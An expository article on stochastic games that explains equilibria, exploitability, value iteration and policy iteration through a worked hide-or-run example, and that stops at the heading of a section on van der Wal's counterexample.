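# Exact equilibrium computation and multi-agent reinforcement learning in stochastic games: what each guarantees and where each fails

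## Stochastic games and what it means to solve one

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, models several decision-makers acting over time in a changing situation. At each step, the players see the current state and choose actions. Their joint choice determines each player's immediate payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Each player therefore has to weigh an action's immediate payoff against the state it may lead to. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) gives the example of firms competing for a market, where this period's decisions help determine the market they will compete in next period.

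Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. It later became a standard framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) surveys the theory of that field, whose applications include Go, poker, robotics and autonomous driving.

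Solving a stochastic game usually means finding an equilibrium, which is a strategy for each player such that no player would do better by changing only their own. Exact methods compute equilibria from a complete description of the game, while in multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents look for them through play. The two approaches share many techniques, but they start from different information and have different theoretical guarantees.

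### The model

A finite stochastic game has six ingredients:

- players, numbered 1 to N
- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions for each player (one action from each player makes a joint action, written $a$)
- a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each player $i$, state $s$ and joint action $a$
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, by which a payoff shrinks for each step of delay

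A stochastic game with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty. If there is only one state, it is a repeated game, in which the players play the same one-shot game every round. Both are simpler than the general model because the environment of a Markov decision process does not adapt to the agent, and players' actions in a repeated game do not change the payoffs available in the next round.

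A game is zero-sum if it has two players with exactly opposed payoffs, and general-sum if payoffs can relate in any way. It is turn-based if only one player acts at each state, as in chess, and simultaneous-move if players choose at the same time without seeing each other's choices. Simultaneous moves generally force players to randomise, because an opponent can exploit predictable play, as in rock-paper-scissors.

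Discounting keeps the totals finite. If no single reward exceeds $M$ in size, a player's discounted total cannot exceed $M/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and the steps after the first $t$ contribute at most $\gamma^t M/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is at most $10M$, and the steps after the 50th contribute at most about $0.05M$. Shapley's own model had no discount factor; instead, play had a positive probability of stopping at every step, whatever the players did (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*). If that probability is always $1-\gamma$, expected payoffs are the same as under discounting by $\gamma$, so results carry over between the two versions.

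### A small example: hide-or-run

A runner hiding behind a bush wants to get home without being hit by a thrower who has one snowball. At each step, the runner chooses to hide or run and the thrower simultaneously chooses to wait or throw. If the runner hides and the thrower waits, nothing changes and they play again. If the runner runs while the thrower waits, the runner gets home and earns 1, and the game ends. If the thrower throws while the runner hides, the snowball is gone, so the runner earns 1 and the game ends. If the runner runs as the thrower throws, the runner is hit and earns 0, and the game ends. The thrower's payoff is always the negative of the runner's.

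*Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) traces the game to Kumar and Shiau in 1981 and to de Alfaro and colleagues in 1998. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) uses it with these same four outcomes, and *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) counts the payoffs from the thrower's side. In both papers, the payoff depends only on whether the runner ever gets home. With a discount factor $\gamma$, getting home after $t$ rounds of hiding and waiting is worth $\gamma^t$, so later arrival is worth less.

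Apart from the finished game, where nothing more can happen, there is only one state. Let $v$ stand for what the runner can expect from being in it. The decision at each step then looks like a one-shot game, with these payoffs to the runner:

| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | $\gamma v$ | 1 |
| Runner runs | 1 | 0 |

This table is a stage game, and every state of a stochastic game has one. Each cell holds the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The difficulty is circularity, since the top-left cell contains $v$, which depends on how the players would play the table. Value iteration, the subject of the next section, resolves this circularity and solves the game.

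### Strategies and what they are worth

A general strategy assigns action probabilities to every possible history of play, but most of this subject uses two much smaller classes. A stationary strategy chooses probabilities from the current state alone, in the same way at every time. In hide-or-run, it is one number per player, the probability $p$ of running or $q$ of throwing. A time-dependent Markov strategy chooses probabilities from the current state and the time. In one that Asadi and colleagues study, the thrower throws with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, which is impossible with a stationary strategy.

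Once every player has a strategy, player $i$'s value from state $s$ is the expected discounted total

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $\pi$ denotes all the strategies together. For stationary strategies there is no need to add up an infinite series. The value of a state equals the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, which gives one linear equation per state, and Fink proved that the system always has exactly one solution. In hide-or-run there is a single equation, and solving it gives the runner

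$$V(p,q) = \frac{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}{1 - \gamma(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If both players toss a fair coin at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, this comes to $0.5/0.775$, or about 0.645.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

Evaluating a set of strategies is easy, then. Saying which set counts as a solution takes more thought, because the best strategy for one player depends on what the others do. The usual answer is the idea that Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, put forward for one-shot games. In a stochastic game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, with each player randomising independently, such that for every player $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative strategy $\pi_i'$,

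$$V_i^{\pi}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. If the others play stationary strategies, player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and some stationary strategy is always among the best replies. So it is enough to check stationary deviations, even though the definition allows any.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players need not randomize independently and may coordinate through a shared signal. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) suggests a common random seed. The condition is that no player gains by deciding, before any signal arrives, to ignore the signals and play a different strategy while the others keep following them. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but some arrangements that meet it are not Nash equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors,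 for example, a signal could pick one of the three items at random for both players to play, so that every round is a tie. A player who opts out in advance faces an opponent who plays each item a third of the time, and still earns zero on average, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who has just seen the signal for rock would win by switching to paper. Correlated equilibrium, an intermediate notion, rules this arrangement out by also requiring that no player gain by deviating after seeing the signal.

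*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) describes the three notions as coinciding in two-player zero-sum games. The example just given suggests that this claim is about payoffs. In a zero-sum game, either player could opt out and secure the value of the game, so every coarse correlated equilibrium must pay exactly that value, though the players' joint behaviour can still be correlated. In general-sum games even the payoffs can differ, so a theorem about one kind of equilibrium may be much less useful than a theorem about another.

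Algorithms mostly reach equilibria only approximately, so there has to be a measure of how far off they are. Exploitability, or the Nash gap, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s_0) - V_i^{\pi}(s_0)\right).$$

Suppose both players in hide-or-run choose by coin toss, still with $\gamma = 0.9$. The runner's best response to this thrower is always to hide, which raises the runner's expected payoff from 0.645 to about 0.909. The thrower's best response to the coin-tossing runner is to throw at once, which lowers that payoff from 0.645 to 0.5. The players' gains are therefore 0.264 and 0.145, and the exploitability is their sum, 0.409, which is large for a game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

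No term in the sum can be negative when the players randomise independently, so the gap is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from the starting state. Papers define the gap differently. *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) divides the sum by the number of players, while *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) takes the largest single gain. With many players, the same accuracy $\varepsilon$ can therefore be quite a different requirement in two papers. The gap also measures payoffs and does not directly measure the distance between strategies. If one action gives a payoff of 1 and another gives 0.99, a player who always picks the second has a gap of only 0.01 but never plays the equilibrium action.

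### When an equilibrium exists

Shapley settled the zero-sum case. His method takes any guess at the value of each state, uses it to write down a stage game at every state, and replaces the guess with the values of those games. Shapley proved that exactly one set of values is unchanged by this operation, and that these are the true values of the stochastic game. Each player also has an optimal stationary strategy, which is to play an optimal mix at every state for the stage game built from the true values. This strategy remains optimal even against opponents who remember the whole history.

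The proof, as Kalogiannis restates it, relies on the inequality that the value of a matrix game cannot change by more than the largest change in any of its entries. The entries of a stage game include the guess multiplied by $\gamma$ (in Shapley's version, by the chance that play continues). Each round of the operation therefore shrinks the gap between two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, and repeating it makes every guess converge to the same point.

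The first existence results for general-sum stochastic games came in 1964. Fink proved that every finite discounted game with any number of players has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, even if each player has a different discount factor. Economists often call such an equilibrium Markov perfect. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved the corresponding result for games with finitely many states but possibly infinite action sets, provided that the action sets are compact, payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the actions, and the chance of stopping never falls below some positive number.

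Fink's argument also uses the shrinking property, but only to show that each player's best-response values are unique when everybody's strategies are held fixed, for the same reason as in Shapley's proof. Fink then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the map from each set of strategies to all its best responses, which shows that some set of strategies is among its own best responses. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a point exists but gives no procedure for finding it, so Fink's proof, unlike Shapley's, can't be run as an algorithm. This difference recurs throughout the subject, and complexity theory later gave reasons to think that no fast general method for finding equilibria exists.

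A general-sum game also need not have a unique equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and either is an equilibrium. One equilibrium can be better for everybody than another, but knowing that an algorithm found an equilibrium does not tell us which one it found.

All three theorems require discounting or a stopping probability that stays above zero. In hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1$, an optimal strategy is no longer guaranteed to exist.

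### Computing from a model, learning from experience

An exact method takes as input every reward and transition probability in the game, and returns a solution or an approximation with a proved error bound. Its drawback is the computing time it needs. Even writing down the input can be difficult, because ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions at every state.

A learner does not have the model, and the main resource it needs is data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of getting it. With a simulator, the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state, as many times as needed. Hide-or-run involves no chance apart from the players' own randomising, so four queries would reveal the entire game. An online learner has to play and observes only the states that play reaches, so a runner who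 always runs gets no data on hiding. An offline learner works from a fixed record of someone else's play and cannot collect more data.

In a game, it also matters what each player can observe about the others. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) considers players who know the rewards and transitions and observe the opponent's actions, players who observe the actions but don't know the model, and players who observe only the state and their own payoffs. Players in the last group may not even know that an opponent exists. If a runner in that position got a payoff of 1 from running yesterday and 0 today, the runner couldn't tell whether an opponent or the weather caused the change. In independent learning, each agent updates from its own observations and payoffs without being told the others' strategies. This is hard because, as Zhang and colleagues explain,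 every agent's environment keeps changing while the others learn, which undermines the standard single-agent convergence proofs.

Many algorithms in the learning literature are not independent in this sense. They start without a model but coordinate the players' updates or solve an equilibrium problem at each step. Ozdaglar and colleagues regard them more as ways of computing an equilibrium than as behaviour to expect from self-interested agents. Their chapter uses "model-based" for players who know the rules, whereas Chen and colleagues use it for an algorithm that estimates the rules from data and then plans as if the estimate were correct.

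### Kinds of guarantee

The theorems about these methods come in several forms, and they are not interchangeable:

- An error bound says how far from a solution the output can be after a given amount of computation.
- Almost-sure convergence says that the output reaches a solution in the limit with probability 1, possibly after an impractically long time.
- Sample complexity is the number of observed transitions needed to reach a stated accuracy, usually with high probability.
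- A regret bound limits the total payoff lost during learning, compared with a benchmark such as the best fixed strategy in hindsight.
- Last-iterate convergence says that the strategies being played settle down.
- Average-iterate convergence says only that their average over time does.

Q-learning, a single-agent method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state, converges almost surely under suitable step sizes. A sample-complexity result instead bounds how much play is needed to reach a given accuracy. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives an algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium to accuracy $\varepsilon$ within roughly $H^5 S A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions available to any one player. Halving the error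 takes about four times as many episodes. For the ten players above, $A$ is 2, although there are 1,024 joint actions.

Even in one-shot games, the last iterate can be far from the average. In fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the opponent's past frequencies of play. Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the frequencies of heads and tails approach one half each, but the players choose the same side in longer and longer runs.

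In a game with states, different ways of averaging the same strategies can give different payoffs, so a guarantee about "the average strategy" holds only for the kind of average that its proof uses. Suppose that a runner spends half of training on "always hide" and half on "always run". Against a thrower who always waits, these strategies earn 0 and 1, so a runner who picks one with equal probability before the game and sticks to it earns 0.5 on average. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a runner who runs with probability one half at every step, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ that runner earns 0.909 against the same thrower.

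## Value iteration in two-player zero-sum games

Shapley's proof that every zero-sum stochastic game has a value also works as an algorithm, which now goes by the name of value iteration. Each round solves the stage games built from the current guess and takes their values as the next guess. Let $v(s)$ be the current guess at what player 1, the maximiser, can expect from state $s$. If player 1 chooses action $a$ and player 2 chooses action $b$, the stage game at $s$ pays player 1

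$$M_v(s)_{ab} = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s').$$

Shapley's operator $T$ turns the guess $v$ into a new guess $Tv$, with

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_x \min_y\; x^{\top} M_v(s)\, y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' action probabilities at $s$. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the maximum and the minimum can change places here without changing the result. Player 1 can therefore secure this amount in the stage game, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting any more.

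### Solving a stage game

Whatever mix $x$ player 1 chooses, the worst case is the column with the lowest expected payoff. So player 1 wants the largest number $w$ such that every column pays at least $w$. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, give this as a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\max w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_a M_{ab} \ge w \ \text{for every } b, \qquad \sum_a x_a = 1, \qquad x_a \ge 0.$$

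Standard solvers handle such problems quickly, and a mirror-image program gives player 2's mix.

Hide-or-run can be solved by hand. If the runner hides with probability $x$, the runner's expected payoff is $x\gamma v + (1-x)$ when the thrower waits and $x$ when the thrower throws. Hiding more often raises the second payoff but lowers the first, so the runner's worst-case payoff is highest when the two are equal, at $x = 1/(2-\gamma v)$. At that point both payoffs equal $x$, so $x$ is also the value of the stage game. One round of value iteration therefore replaces $v$ with $1/(2-\gamma v)$.

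### Why the guesses converge

Shapley's proof relies on the fact that a matrix game's value can't change by more than the largest change in any of its entries. This holds because player 1 can use an optimal mixed strategy from either game in the other, and the payoff it guarantees drops by at most that much.

In the stage games that two guesses, $v$ and $u$, produce at the same state, corresponding entries differ only by $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $v$ and $u$, so

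$$\|Tv - Tu\| \le \gamma\, \|v - u\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute difference over all states. In other words, $T$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$.

It follows that $T$ has at most one fixed point, because the distance between two fixed points would have to be at most $\gamma$ times itself, and hence zero. A fixed point $v^*$ does exist, since each step from one guess to the next is at most $\gamma$ times as long as the step before, which forces the guesses to converge. After $k$ rounds, the error satisfies

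$$\|v_k - v^*\| \le \gamma^k\, \|v_0 - v^*\|.$$

Shapley's argument, as Kalogiannis retells it, shows that $v^*$ is the value of the infinite game. Suppose first that play stops after $t$ steps and player 1 then receives $v^*$ of the state reached, discounted by $\gamma^t$. If player 1 always plays an optimal mix for the stage game built from $v^*$, each step preserves the guarantee, so player 1 secures at least $v^*(s_0)$ from the starting state $s_0$, whatever player 2 does. Replacing the final payment with the rewards from continued play changes the total by at most $2\gamma^t R/(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the largest reward, and this bound vanishes as $t$ grows. The same argument with the players reversed shows that player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $v^*(s_0)$.

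If $v_0$ is zero everywhere, each intermediate guess $v_k$ is the value of the game that ends after $k$ steps.

### When to stop

The error bound above involves $v^*$, which is unknown during the computation. What the computation does reveal is the residual $\rho = \|Tv - v\|$, the amount by which the latest round changed the guess. Since $v^* = Tv^*$,

$$\|v - v^*\| \le \|v - Tv\| + \|Tv - Tv^*\| \le \rho + \gamma \|v - v^*\|,$$

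so $v$ is within $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values, and $Tv$ is within $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$. A program can stop as soon as the second number falls below the accuracy it needs, and the result comes with a proof of its error.

The stage games in that last round also supply strategies. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, prove that if both players use optimal mixes for the stage games built from $v$, neither can gain more than

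$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\rho$$

by deviating. To see why, hold player 2's mixes fixed. Player 1 then faces a Markov decision process, whose own update is also a contraction with factor $\gamma$. Applied to $v$, that update gives exactly $Tv$, because player 2's mixes are optimal in those stage games. By the reasoning of the previous paragraph, player 1's best response is worth an amount within $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of $Tv$. The payoff when player 2 best-responds to player 1 is also within that distance of $Tv$. The two payoffs are thus at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and in a zero-sum game their difference is the exploitability. The bound therefore covers the sum of both players' gains.

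The number of rounds needed depends mainly on the discount factor. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $k$ rounds starting from zero are enough if $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ is at most the allowed error. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, this means $100 \times 0.99^k \le 0.01$, or 917 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the count is only 66, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ it is 11,508. Accuracy has a smaller effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each further decimal place adds about 229 rounds. The number of states and actions doesn't affect the count, though it does determine how much work each round takes. No better general bound is possible from this starting point, because a one-state game with a reward of 1 at every step needs all 917 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01.

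Solvers return slightly inaccurate answers to the stage games, and these errors accumulate. The bounds of Badger and colleagues imply that an error of up to $\delta$ in each stage game can add about $2\gamma(3+\gamma)\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the guarantee on the strategies. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about $79{,}000\,\delta$, so a guarantee of 0.01 requires solving the stage games to about seven decimal places. This precision is practical because the computation needed to solve the linear program grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

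### Hide-or-run with a discount factor of one half

With $\gamma = 1/2$, each round replaces $v$ with $1/(2 - v/2)$. Starting from zero, the first four rounds give:

| Round | Value | Decimal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.5858 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5000 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 0.5714 | 0.0144 |
| 3 | 7/12 | 0.5833 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 24/41 | 0.5854 | 0.0004 |

The limit must satisfy $v = 1/(2 - v/2)$, which rearranges to $v^2 - 4v + 2 = 0$. The roots are $2 - \sqrt{2}$ and $2 + \sqrt{2}$, and the second is impossible because the runner cannot earn more than 1. The game is worth $2 - \sqrt{2}$ to the runner, or about 0.5858. The runner hides with that same probability and runs with probability $\sqrt{2} - 1$, about 0.4142. The payoff table is symmetric, so the thrower waits with probability 0.5858 and throws with probability 0.4142.

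The fourth round's error can be bounded without knowing the limit. The change from 7/12 to 24/41 is 1/492, and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 1 here, so 24/41 must be within 1/492 of the true value. In that round's strategies, the runner hides and the thrower waits, each with probability 24/41. Their exploitability is at most 2/492, or about 0.004. The runner's best response is to always hide, which earns 17/29, and the thrower's is to always throw, which holds the runner to 24/41. The true exploitability is the difference, 1/1189, or about 0.0008, so the bound is correct but loose.

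The error in the table shrinks almost sixfold in each round, although the theory guarantees only that it will at least halve. It shrinks faster because the guess $v$ appears in just one of the four cells, where the runner hides and the thrower waits. Near the solution, play reaches that cell with probability $0.5858^2$, about 0.34, and discounting halves the effect of any error there, so each round multiplies the error by about 0.17. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the corresponding factor is 9/11. The estimate for hide-or-run is then within 0.01 of the game's value after 15 rounds, and the stopping rule certifies this after 30, far fewer than the 917 that a program might need in the worst case. Checking the residual as the computation runs can therefore save many rounds compared with fixing their number in advance.

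### Irrational values and the meaning of "exact"

The value of hide-or-run is irrational, even though its rewards, probabilities and discount factor are all rational. This can't happen in a one-shot matrix game, because the solution of its linear program comes from linear equations with rational coefficients. In a stochastic game, the unknown value appears inside the matrix, and solving for it can produce polynomial equations of higher degree. Shapley remarked on this in 1953, according to *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues, 2017). Value iteration from a rational starting point produces only rational estimates, so in such a game it can get arbitrarily close to the value but never reach it.

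The equations that determine the values can have a much higher degree than a quadratic. A number is algebraic if it is a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, and its degree is the lowest degree of any such polynomial. Hansen and colleagues prove that with $N$ states, $m$ actions per player in each state and rational data, the values are algebraic numbers of degree at most $(2m+5)^N$, and that some games reach degree $m^{N-1}$. For example, some games with ten states and two actions per player reach degree 512.

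Even a game with only one state where play continues can have an irrational value. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, study such games without a discount factor, where play may stop after any pair of actions, as in Shapley's original model. They prove that every real algebraic number of degree $m$ is the value of some such game with rational data and $m$ actions per player, and they give a game with three actions per player whose value is exactly $\sqrt[3]{3}$. With five or more actions per player, some of these values have no formula in terms of square roots, cube roots and higher roots, because some polynomials of degree five or more can't be solved that way.

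For this reason, solving a simultaneous-move game "exactly" usually means computing its value to any desired accuracy, with a proof that the accuracy has been reached. Hansen and colleagues represent the value itself exactly, by giving a polynomial and an interval in which the value is the polynomial's only root. For hide-or-run at $\gamma = 1/2$, the polynomial $v^2 - 4v + 2$ and the interval from 0 to 1 represent the value in this way.

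Their algorithm guesses the value of one state and treats arrival at that state as the end of the game, with the guess as the payoff. It solves the smaller game that remains, then computes the value of the stage game at the chosen state and compares it with the guess. In hide-or-run, a guess of 1/2 is too low because it produces 4/7, and a guess of 3/4 is too high because it produces 8/13. Repeatedly halving the interval gives an approximation good enough to identify the polynomial. For any fixed number of states $N$, the running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the exponent is of order $O(N)^{N^2}$. With three states, this is $3^9 = 19{,}683$ before including the hidden constant. *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (2018) gives another algorithm for exact discounted values, which takes time polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies. A game with 20 states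 and two actions each has about a million of these per player. These results show what is computable in principle, but a certified decimal is more useful for most purposes.

### Turn-based games

Turn-based games avoid these difficulties. If only one player acts at a state, the stage game has a single row or a single column. Winnicki and Srikant (2023) point out in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the update then needs only a maximum or a minimum. No linear program is necessary, and neither player needs to randomise. When both players use pure stationary strategies, the values solve a system of linear equations, so rational data give rational values. Value iteration may still take infinitely many rounds to reach those values, but once its estimates are close enough to identify optimal actions, solving the linear equations once gives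 the exact answer.

The value of hide-or-run depends on the order of moves. If the thrower sees the runner's choice first, the thrower can wait whenever the runner hides and throw whenever the runner runs, so the game is worth 0. If the runner sees the thrower's choice first, the runner can hide from a throw and run otherwise, so the game is worth 1. In both cases the value is rational and both players use pure strategies. The value is irrational, about 0.5858, only when neither player can see the other's choice before moving.

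However, a game can have rational values even when players must randomise to play optimally. Avrachenkov and colleagues list at least five classes of games whose values are rational whenever the data are rational. These include turn-based games and games in which only one player's actions affect the transitions. In the second class, both players may have to randomise. Rational values are not necessarily easy to find. In 2012, Hansen and colleagues described finding a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games as a famous open problem when the discount factor is part of the input.

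### What the method needs

Value iteration needs the full model, since every entry of every stage game combines a reward with an average of the values of possible next states. Minimax-Q, its sampled version, uses observed transitions instead.

Each round also has to visit every state. With $S$ states, and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, filling in the stage games takes on the order of $S^2AB$ operations. For 1,000 states and ten actions each, that is 100 million operations per round, not counting those needed to solve the linear programs. Filling in the games takes fewer operations if each pair of actions can lead to only a few states, which Winnicki and Srikant describe as typical.

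Value iteration is weakest when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. Adding another 9 to the end of $\gamma$ lengthens the input by one digit but multiplies the worst-case number of rounds by more than ten. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, reaching an error of 0.01 can take about 18 million rounds. At $\gamma = 1$, the update is no longer a contraction, so the error bounds no longer hold.

Badger and colleagues measured running times on random games with 200 to 1,000 states, up to ten actions per player in each state, and discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Value iteration took a median of 253 seconds, while the fastest methods took 2.3. The faster methods save time by computing the long-run value of the current strategies before solving the stage games again, but not all of them are guaranteed to converge.

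## Policy iteration and when it fails to converge

Value iteration often continues long after the players' strategies have settled, because its estimate of what those strategies earn is still converging. Policy iteration ("policy" is the usual word for a stationary strategy in reinforcement learning) avoids these extra rounds by solving for the long-run payoff directly. The method always converges with one player, but its natural extension to two players can cycle forever.

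### One player

Howard's 1960 method for Markov decision processes alternates between two steps. The evaluation step computes the value of the current policy at every state by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. The improvement step then switches each state to the action that would be best if the old policy were followed afterward.

Suppose the thrower in hide-or-run tosses a coin at every step, with $\gamma = 1/2$, and the runner starts with "always run". This policy is worth 1/2. Hiding once and then running is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0.625$, so the runner switches to "always hide". That policy is worth exactly 2/3, and policy iteration stops because running is worth less, at 1/2. Value iteration on the same problem gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on, which approaches 2/3 but never reaches it.

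The new policy can't be worse than the old one, because following it for one step and then reverting to the old policy is at least as good as the old policy from every state. Following it for two steps is therefore at least as good as following it for one, and so on indefinitely. There are finitely many pure policies and the values never fall, so the method stops after finitely many rounds, as *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012) notes.

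### Why a second player complicates this

That argument assumes the environment stays the same while the policy improves, but an opponent may change its strategy. Suppose the runner tosses a coin at every step and the thrower always waits, again with $\gamma = 1/2$. The runner earns 2/3 and could earn 1 by always running. But switching to always running lowers the runner's guaranteed payoff against any thrower from 1/2 to 0, because the thrower can throw.

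If the players take turns best-responding, they never settle on a pair of strategies. The runner runs because the thrower waits, so the thrower switches to throwing, the runner switches to hiding, the thrower goes back to waiting, and the runner runs again. A workable method has to choose strategies by solving the stage games, where each player already allows for the other's reply. The main design question is how to treat the opponent in the evaluation step.

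### Hoffman and Karp: evaluate against a best response

The Hoffman-Karp method evaluates player 1's strategy against player 2's best response. According to *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026), Hoffman and Karp introduced it in 1966 for a class of games with long-run average payoffs, and Denardo extended it to discounted games in 1967.

Let $g_x(s)$ be the payoff that a stationary strategy $x$ guarantees player 1 from state $s$. Each round has two steps:

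1. Hold $x$ fixed and solve player 2's Markov decision process in full, which gives $g_x$.
2. Build the stage games from $g_x$ and let player 1's optimal mixes in them be the new strategy $x'$.

With $T$ for Shapley's operator, which replaces a guess with the values of its stage games, convergence follows from

$$g_{x'} \ge T g_x \ge g_x.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the old mix secures $g_x(s)$ in the stage game at $s$, and an optimal mix secures at least as much. For the left-hand inequality, note that player 1 secures $Tg_x$ by using $x'$ once and then receiving $g_x$ of the next state. Since $Tg_x$ is at least $g_x$, using $x'$ for another step before receiving this payment cannot lower the guarantee. Repeating the argument indefinitely gives $g_{x'}$, which is therefore at least $Tg_x$.

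No guarantee can exceed the true value $v^*$, so each round brings player 1 at least as close to $v^*$ as a round of value iteration from the same point would. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (2013) makes the same comparison for turn-based games and adds that the method never visits a strategy twice, so it must stop because these games have finitely many pure strategies. In a simultaneous-move game there are infinitely many mixed strategies, so the method may approach $v^*$ without reaching it and needs a stopping rule.

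The drawback is that each round requires solving an entire Markov decision process, and sometimes this extra work gives no improvement over value iteration. In hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1/2$, a runner who starts from the guess 0 hides half the time. The thrower's best response is to throw at once, which ends the game and leaves the runner with 1/2. The runner next hides with probability 4/7, the thrower's best response is again to throw at once, and the runner's guarantee rises to 4/7. The next two values are 7/12 and 24/41. Value iteration produces the same sequence without solving any decision processes.

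### Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak: evaluate the pair

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a cheaper evaluation in 1969. From the current guess $v$, solve the stage games and keep both players' optimal mixes, $x$ and $y$. Then compute what this pair of strategies earns if neither player ever changes. Let $r_{xy}$ be the expected reward at each state and $P_{xy}$ the matrix of transition probabilities under the pair. The new guess $v'$ solves the linear system

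$$v' = r_{xy} + \gamma P_{xy}\, v'.$$

This is Newton's method applied to Shapley's equation $Tv - v = 0$. Newton's method replaces a function with its tangent at the current point and jumps to where the tangent is zero. When the optimal mixes are unique, a small change in the entries of a stage game changes its value by the average of those changes, weighted by how often the players reach each cell. The derivative of $T$ at $v$ is therefore $\gamma P_{xy}$, and the Newton step is

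$$v' = v + (I - \gamma P_{xy})^{-1}(Tv - v).$$

Substituting $Tv = r_{xy} + \gamma P_{xy} v$ gives $v' = (I - \gamma P_{xy})^{-1} r_{xy}$, which solves the linear system above. Badger and colleagues describe the method as minimising the squared residual, the sum over states of $(Tv - v)^2$, which leads to the same step.

In hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1/2$ and a starting guess of 0, both players randomise evenly in the first stage game. This pair of strategies has value $0.5/(1 - 0.125) = 4/7$. With 4/7 as the next guess, the runner hides and the thrower waits, each with probability 7/12, and the new pair has value 140/239.

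| Round | Value | Decimal | Error | Value iteration reaches it in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000000 | 0.5858 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 0.571429 | 0.0144 | 2 |
| 2 | 140/239 | 0.585774 | 0.000012 | 6 |
| 3 | 161564/275807 | 0.585786 | below $10^{-11}$ | 14 |

The exact value is $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or 0.585786 to six places. Near the solution, each round of policy iteration roughly squares the error, whereas a round of value iteration multiplies it by about 0.17. Each round of policy iteration takes more computation, however, because it also solves a linear system. With 1,000 states, standard elimination takes on the order of a billion operations, compared with 100 million for filling in stage games with ten actions per player. Policy iteration usually still takes less computation overall because it needs fewer rounds.

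### Van der Wal's counterexample

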